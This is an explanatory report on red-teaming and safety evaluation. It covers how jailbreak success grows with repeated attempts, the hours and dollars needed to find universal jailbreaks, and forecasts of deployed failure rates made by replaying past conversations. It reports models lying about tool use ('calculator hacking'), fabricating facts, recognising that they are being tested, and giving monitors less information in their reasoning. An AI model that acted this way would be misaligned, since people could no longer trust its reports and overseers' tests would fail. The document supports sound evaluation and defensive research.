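Suppose ASR@100 is 30%. If every goal has the same chance of success per attempt, p, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.7 and p is about 0.36%. Each further 100 attempts succeed on 30% of the remaining goals, so after 1,000 attempts only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the goals remain, and ASR@1,000 is 97%. But if 30% of the goals always succeed and the other 70% never do, the ASR stays at 30%.

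### Letting the goals differ

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called SABER, which gives each goal its own success probability, θ. They assume these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

If attempts are independent, all N attempts at a goal fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the density simply replaces β with β + N, so the average over all goals has an exact form. It uses the gamma function, Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions:

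1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α). Writing C for the first ratio gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C N^(−α).

The exponent α describes how success probabilities are distributed among the hardest goals. After N attempts, most of the unreached goals have a success probability below about 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of goals with a success probability below a small value x is proportional to x^α. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore leaves 10^(−0.4), or 40%, of the remaining goals unreached. In the example, the unreached share falls from 70% to 28%, so ASR@1,000 is 72% instead of 97%.

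| Attempts per goal | Equally hard goals | Spread with α = 0.4 | 30% always succeed, 70% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 72% | 30% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 89% | 30% |

An attacker would need about 840 attempts per goal to reach 95% of equally hard goals, but about 73,000 with the spread.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

An evaluator with plenty of stored attempts can calculate ASR@N without any model of difficulty. If k of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is

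1 − (M − k choose N) / (M choose N).

If 2 of 100 attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success within 50 attempts is 75%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this figure describes an attacker only if the attempts differ, since 100 identical responses amount to one attempt. To check this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses per goal by the number of attempts. In its main experiments this ratio was between 0.97 and 1, meaning nearly all responses were distinct.

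The exact formula can't go beyond M attempts. Treating k/M as a goal's true success probability allows extrapolation to larger N, but it gives any goal with no observed successes a zero chance of success at every N. A goal with a true success probability of 0.3% has a 74% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues instead choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, so a goal with no successes counts as hard rather than impossible. They then use the measured ASR@n as an anchor. Since 1 − ASR@n ≈ C n^(−α), dividing the same expression for N by this one cancels C:

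ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The tests of this *anchored estimator* covered 159 harmful goals, three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, it forecast ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, which doesn't match its table of results. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

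The average error makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because in five of the 12 combinations the true ASR@1,000 was above 98%, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. In one of these, the forecast was 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%. The error was 2.3 points, but the forecast implied about six unreached goals when there were two.

The method needs a reasonable number of goals as well as attempts. The average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 goals to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. The paper's confidence interval for the anchored forecast accounts for uncertainty in α but not in ASR@n. If the 159 goals are a sample from a wider range, an ASR@100 of 30% already has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

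The anchor also has to be measured at enough attempts for the power law to hold. An exact Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and an ASR@100 of 30% would have a β of about 70, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate at 100 attempts. The exact ASR@1,000 would be 66.5%, not the 72% that the power law predicts. Feng and colleagues say that β is usually below 2 in practice, and they give a correction for other cases.

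Differences in α can also reverse a ranking. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack (A) had a higher ASR than another (B) on a single attempt, but B overtook A at 15 attempts. By 200 attempts, B had succeeded on 83% of goals and A on 67%, and by 1,000, B had succeeded on 93% and A on 75%. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the exponent works out to about 0.5 for B and 0.2 for A. The ranking of two models under the same attack could reverse in the same way, so a developer who compared them on one attempt per goal might release the one that is weaker against an attacker who tries many times.

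The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR, but the estimate is very sensitive to α. In the worked example, where α is 0.4, an attacker needs an estimated 73,000 attempts to reach 95% of goals. The estimate rises to 660,000 if α is 0.3 and falls to 20,000 if α is 0.5. The same changes in α move the forecast for ASR@1,000 only to 65% and 78%, respectively. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means risk grows quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.) They tested this calculation on easier cases, starting from 200 attempts when the true answers were between 223 and 484.

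### The shape of the curve

The power law is in dispute. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found an early version of it by fitting curves to repeated attacks:

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b).

When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly the same as 1 − ASR, so the law from Hughes's team nearly matches the one that Feng's team derived. At lower rates the two laws differ. If the ASR is 30% at 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.4, the law from Hughes's team gives 62% at 1,000 attempts, while the law from Feng's team gives 72%.

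Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts at each of 159 goals, then forecast the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from the straight line, in the attacker's favour.

The chance of failing every attempt at any one goal falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so it is surprising that the average over goals follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this with the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed that each goal follows an exponential curve, and proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities θ near zero is proportional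 to θ^(b−1). The Beta distribution is one of several with this property. Llama 3 8B departed from the power law because the attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard goals to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the tail arises partly because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty. The exponent therefore depends on the set of goals as much as on the model, and it may not hold for real attackers' goals.

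Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks add an exponential factor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

If some goals are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest goal has some minimum chance of success per attempt, that minimum sets μ, and the exponential term eventually dominates. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, an ASR of 30% at 100 attempts would rise to 89% at 1,000 and 99.9994% at 10,000.

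Halder's team tested Llama and OLMo models, with another language model as the judge. Without an attack, the curves followed a power law. Under attack, the curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed sharply from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They interpret these results as reflecting how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

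*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects both the fixed exponent and the exponential crossover. In its model, the logarithm of a goal's success probability roughly follows a bell curve. The density of the success probability therefore falls toward zero faster than any power of that probability, so the exponent keeps growing, roughly in proportion to log N. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no plateau.

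The reply to Halder's team is that, with a finite set of goals, the unreached share is an average of finitely many exponentials. Once attackers have reached all but the hardest goal, only that goal matters, and the curve becomes a pure exponential whatever the wider distribution looks like. Biroli checked this by taking random subsets of 400 goals. The larger the subset, the more attempts it took before the curve began to turn exponential.

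To test forecasting, Biroli fitted the model to 100 attempts per goal on two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and predicted the results up to 10,000 attempts. The predictions of the share of goals left unreached were off by an average of 0.09 nines on both models, or a factor of 1.2. SABER's predictions were off by 0.22 and 0.29 nines, or factors of 1.7 and 1.9. However, each of those 100 attempts had 300 sampled responses, so the fit used 30,000 responses per goal to predict an experiment with 10,000. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then fewer than one goal in 1,000 remained unreached, which is less than half a goal out of 400.

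Biroli's judges are a larger problem. On the same responses, one judge, Granite, flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and another, the HarmBench classifier, flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 79% of HarmBench's flags but only 14% of Granite's, so about 3.8% of all responses were false alarms by Granite. False alarms add up over repeated attempts. They can also keep every goal's apparent success probability above a minimum, which is the condition for exponential growth in Halder's account. They could have produced some of the crossover in either study.

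The drifting exponent has better support than the explanation for the crossover. Biroli found the drift with both judges, and the forecasts remained more accurate than SABER's when a response counted as harmful only if both judges flagged it. A growing exponent would also explain why Hughes's forecasts were too low for highly vulnerable models, and why the anchored estimator was too low in nine of 12 tests. But with HarmBench's labels, Biroli saw no crossover within 10,000 attempts, so the evidence about its cause comes mainly from the less reliable judge. Biroli's random perturbations also differ from the attacks Halder's team used, and Biroli didn't reanalyse their data.

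Testing more goals would show whether the crossover comes from a real minimum or from the finite set of goals. It should stay near N = ν/μ (400 attempts in the example above) if there is a real minimum, and move outwards as the set grows if there isn't. Even if 400 tested goals all lie above some minimum, the rule of three allows up to 0.75% of the wider population to lie below it. To measure the exponent at an ASR of 99%, with 100 goals still unreached, an evaluator would need 10,000 goals that weren't variations on a few templates. People would also have to check the successes, and both sides would have to use the same attacks. Until then, it is reasonable to forecast results for ten times as many attempts as were tested, but a forecast for 1,000 times as many is a guess.

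### Hours and dollars

The number of attempts is a poor measure for comparing attacks that need different amounts of resources per attempt. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compared four types of attack by the computation the attacker used, and fitted attack success with an exponential curve that levels off at a ceiling. This measure omits the work of devising the attack, which can take the most effort.

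The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures how many hours its testers need to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The first attack was already public and succeeded on 98% of requests, while the second was new and succeeded on 89%. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

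The time also varied within the same period. It was 30 minutes for one recent model and about five hours for another from a different provider. For a single model, it was about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another category, so a developer's figure for its best-defended category is a poor guide to its other categories.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests, calls time to break "a pretty rough metric". Each published time comes from one successful search. If breaks arrived at random at a constant rate, the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 39 or more about 5% of the time, so a 40-fold gap between two single searches is only just convincing by itself. The second model also resisted the public attack, which is better evidence of progress.

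Evaluators could narrow the uncertainty by using several teams and measuring breaks per hour of skilled effort. Suppose ten teams have 20 hours each. Four succeed, after 5, 8, 12 and 15 hours, and six run out of time. That makes four breaks in 160 hours, or one every 40 hours, with a 95% interval from 16 to 147 hours. Leaving out the six unsuccessful teams would give an average of 10 hours and make the model look much easier to break.

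FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures resistance to attack in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a toolkit and another 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse (chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber).

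| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 guided attacks | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, and the true costs could be far higher. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the rule of three limits the share of universal attacks to 0.3%, but only among attacks that this toolkit can produce. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says the prices measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for it. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested, whereas the technical report requires success in only one.

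Measuring attacks in hours or dollars includes the search for an attack, which a success rate per attempt leaves out. Someone might fail for seven hours, then find a universal jailbreak that works on 89% of requests. Against that jailbreak, the model has 0.05 nines of reliability, however many it had during the search. Until the developer blocks the jailbreak, other people can reuse it with almost no time or money, so the hours and dollars spent on the first break overstate what later ones require. The institute's testers reused an existing attack in this way when they broke the earlier model in 10 minutes.

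### Attackers who learn

All the curves so far are for an attacker who learns nothing from failure. Suppose a model has five nines of reliability per attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 69,000 of them for an even chance of success. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to multiply the chance of success on the next attempt by 1.1, an even chance takes about 93 attempts.

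With a sixth nine, the first attacker would need ten times as many attempts, or 690,000, while the second would need only about 24 more. The 10% figure is hypothetical, and real attackers improve in jumps and get stuck, but with any steady proportional improvement, each added nine adds a fixed number of attempts instead of multiplying them. Nines measured on a fixed set of attacks are therefore a poor measure of protection against an attacker who adapts.

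In FAR.AI's tests, expert guidance raised the share of universal attacks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random and guided attacks exposed largely the same weak spots in these two models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area. Cheap random testing may therefore be a good way to find weak spots, even though it greatly underestimates how easily an expert can exploit them. Neither set of attacks adapted to the model's responses during the test, because Timm and colleagues left such methods for a later version.

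Attack success also depends on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. It found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An ASR measured with last year's attacking model could therefore underestimate the ASR with this year's. Greater capability doesn't seem to protect a model much against human attackers, though. Using data from a public competition with human attackers, the AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

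Attackers also improve over the years. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks, and expects this to continue. A time to break measured in 2025 therefore depends on the methods testers had then, and the same model could take less time to break now.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much a clean test result can depend on which attacks were tried. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had addressed it. Two weeks later, the model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. If FAR.AI had run the same test in early June, it might well have found no successful attack, even though someone else already had one.

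## Predicting a new model's failure rates from past conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer has no record of how it behaves with the public, but has millions of conversations with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to use those conversations, called *deployment simulation*. The researchers replayed old conversations using new models, forecast how often each model would fail in ordinary use, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

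The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing names and account details. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Discard the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody had listed, and add any to the list.
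4. Fix the instructions for a judge, which is another language model, and have it check the replies for each kind of failure. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

A forecast of 20 in 100,000 here means 20 failures per 100,000 replies, not per 100,000 conversations or users.

### The test on the GPT-5 series

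Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

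The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, or 4.7 down to 2.5 nines.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were blind, though the second set came after the model's release. The team registered the first set in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the second on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, the team found and corrected two errors in the comparison baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

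### Why the error is a ratio

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. They use a ratio because an error of 10 per 100,000 replies would hardly matter for a behaviour that occurs 322 times in 100,000, but would matter a lot for one that occurs twice. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. The base-10 logarithm of this ratio, about 0.3, is the error in nines. The team adds half a failure to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

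OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 nines, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models).

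A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some failures are far more common than others in every model. Last year's rates alone are enough to predict that invented facts will outnumber extremist content, so the simulation has to be compared with a simpler forecast that uses only those rates.

### Against the previous model's rate

The cheapest forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, that means using GPT-5.2's actual rates. The table gives six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

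| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
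| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would give. The median error across all 20 was about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66).

That test used a different score, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right. It penalises a twofold error about 100 times as much at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000, so fabricated facts, the most common behaviour, had a large influence on the result. One of the two corrections was to GPT-5.2's rate for this behaviour, which the team had copied as 74 instead of 267.7. That error made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

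The simulation was closer than assuming no change on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group, which a developer most needs to know about. By definition, though, assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor on every behaviour in this group and by less on the rest. Nobody can tell before release which group a behaviour will fall into, so a developer can't use the simulation for one group and last year's rate for the other.

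### Against challenging prompts

The other baseline was OpenAI's existing safety test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the team converted the test's failure rates into predictions for ordinary use. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the test rates and actual rates of three earlier models.

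The simulation was closer on six of the nine kinds (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. A forecast from a line through three points can also be far off. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the test found no failures by GPT-5.4, which the line converted to a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

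In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rates for forbidden content (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). A change counted as large if the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and the changes were measured over three successive releases. The exact 95% intervals are wide, at 64% to nearly 100% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where that test found no failures by any model and the team counted each tie as a miss. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right about 20 and the challenging prompts about 16.

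Williams and colleagues predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall by comparing two simulated rates, one for the new model and one for the old model replying to its own past conversations. This helps because a bias that affects both rates equally cancels out. The same comparison could also improve the forecasts of the rates themselves. When the team replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2, they got 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, although the actual rate had been 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast by the same proportion turns 36.5 into 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. Over the nine kinds of forbidden content, this adjustment would have cut the average error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The gain is small and was calculated after the actual rates were known, but the adjustment uses only data that the developer has before release.

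### Where the errors come from

Forecasts can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If A is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and B the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's, then

forecast / actual = (A / B) × (B / actual).

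A/B is the error from using old conversations, and B/actual is the error from an unrealistic replay. In nines, the two errors add, so they partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

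**Users and topics can change between releases.** The conversations with GPT-5.2 ran from December 11 to January 31, and those used to check GPT-5.4 ran from March 12 to 26. People may have asked less about holiday plans and more about exams by then, and a better model may attract harder tasks. The factor of 2.5 is an upper limit on this effect only for these releases. A new product or tool could have a much larger effect on what people ask.

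Replaying a conversation introduces an error because every earlier reply came from the old model. For example, a new model might have answered the opening question better, so the user would never have sent an angry message in response. The new model might also imitate the old model's habits. A/B includes this error too, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the error from a change in users. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

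**Sampling error.** The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking was based on about three replies. A 95% interval needs about 24 failures to stay within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, or a rate of 12 per 100,000 in a sample of this size. Eight of the 20 forecasts were below that rate, and for those even a perfect simulation could easily have been off by more than the median error.

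**Judge error.** The same judge produced both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so its mistakes don't show up as forecast errors and can even hide real ones. Suppose the true rate is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 8 after release, but the judge also wrongly flags 10 acceptable replies per 100,000 both times. The measured rates are then 12 and 18, so a forecast that was off by a factor of 4 appears to be off by a factor of only 1.5. The rarer the behaviour, the more false alarms make the forecast look better than it is. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues don't give the judges' false-positive rates in this paper.

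### Change within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical behaviour, the weekly failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, came with new models.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. If the 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week had about 14,000, and a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and other settings during each deployment, which could raise or lower a rate even if the users stayed the same.

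If a model's failure rate was 20 per 100,000 in one month and 30 in another, a published drop from 30 to 20 after an upgrade is weak evidence that the new model is safer. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts drew on a longer period. Using only recent conversations gives a smaller sample, which increases the sampling error for rare behaviours.

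### Calculator hacking

The third step of the method looks for failures that nobody has defined yet. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knows of in ChatGPT over these releases. Their automatic search found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so the method would have caught it before release. GPT-5 didn't do this, so the old conversations contained no examples to copy.

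One success is limited evidence, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, particularly since calculator hacking was unusually easy to find. In GPT-5.1 it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. The simulation also made its worst forecast for this behaviour. It implied that the rate would fall from 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The simulation was much better at finding that a failure exists than at estimating how often it will happen.

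The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues conclude that none had a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 (4.5 nines). At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 examples on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. The conclusion assumes that the search always finds any behaviour with ten or more examples, and one past success isn't enough to establish that.

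### Agents and their tools

A coding agent's session is harder to replay than a chat, which requires only text. The agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other services, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. To measure realism, they showed a judge the real and simulated versions of a session and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of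 the code from the session's date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

### Do models recognise a replay?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it will with the public, which would make forecasts of its failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of replayed ones.

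The team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concludes that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", which seemed a fair summary for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats.

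It is less clearly true of newer models working as agents. In September 2026 OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so differences between models, rather than the replay, may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on another result, in which a judge shown the real and replayed sessions side by side mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

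A tool that behaves oddly may be one trigger for this suspicion. A comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions error messages and files that have changed since the model last read them. Both also happen in real use, so some of the suspicion would arise even without a test.

Whether the models suspected they were being tested affects how much to trust the comparison between them. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so suspicion stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Suspicion that a model didn't write down still could, and the same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than Sol's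 did.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations with its users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed the last turn of about 100,000 of these conversations with five models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with OpenAI's private figures.

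The resulting predictions were within about one nine of the actual rate, or a factor of 11, in 95% of cases. The correlation was 0.65. In the main study, which covered three of these models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested with WildChat, at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were more than a year older than the behaviour.

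Predicted failure rates could correlate with real ones simply because some kinds of failure are common in every model, so ranking the models on each kind separately is a harder test. On this test, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. Williams and colleagues found that using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough to tell which model is safer on a particular failure.

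Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. Unless a few extreme cases dominate that figure, it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. It is still plausible that predictions from WildChat would be worse for these failures, because two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

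Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the judge worked without it, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing that the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat test may measure something that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also worry that GPT-5.4 might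 favour models from OpenAI, its developer. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

The study supports using public conversations to roughly estimate the rates of common failures in chat. Outsiders would still lack the private rates that Sheahan and Carroll used to find where the predictions were wrong, and WildChat gets further out of date each year.

### The rarest failure a replay can reveal

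By the rule of three, a sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a failure if the failure rate is three divided by the sample size. One example may not be enough to notice a new kind of failure, and for a 95% chance of at least ten examples, the rate must be about five times as high.

| Replies | Rate for one example | Nines | Rate for ten examples | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
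| 100,000 (WildChat) | 3.0 per 100,000 | 4.5 | 15.7 per 100,000 | 3.8 |
| 200,000 (GPT-5.2) | 1.5 per 100,000 | 4.8 | 7.9 per 100,000 | 4.1 |
| 700,000 (GPT-5.4) | 0.43 per 100,000 | 5.4 | 2.2 per 100,000 | 4.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.03 per 100,000 | 6.5 | 0.16 per 100,000 | 5.8 |

OpenAI gives the limit of its experiments as one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average and could easily contain none.

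Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users held one conversation a week, it would happen about 120 times a week. A developer could wait for cases of a minor fault to appear and then fix the cause, but even one case of a model helping with a biological weapon might be unacceptable.

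Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the imbalance, as in importance sampling. But this method can only draw on existing conversations. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, few people will have asked the predecessor for it, and an attacker who studies the new model will write prompts that aren't in the old logs. OpenAI therefore continues to use targeted tests of rare, severe risks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for inputs that cause serious failures and can find a one-in-ten-million failure within hours if they guess the right prompt.

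## Trends in failure rates across model versions

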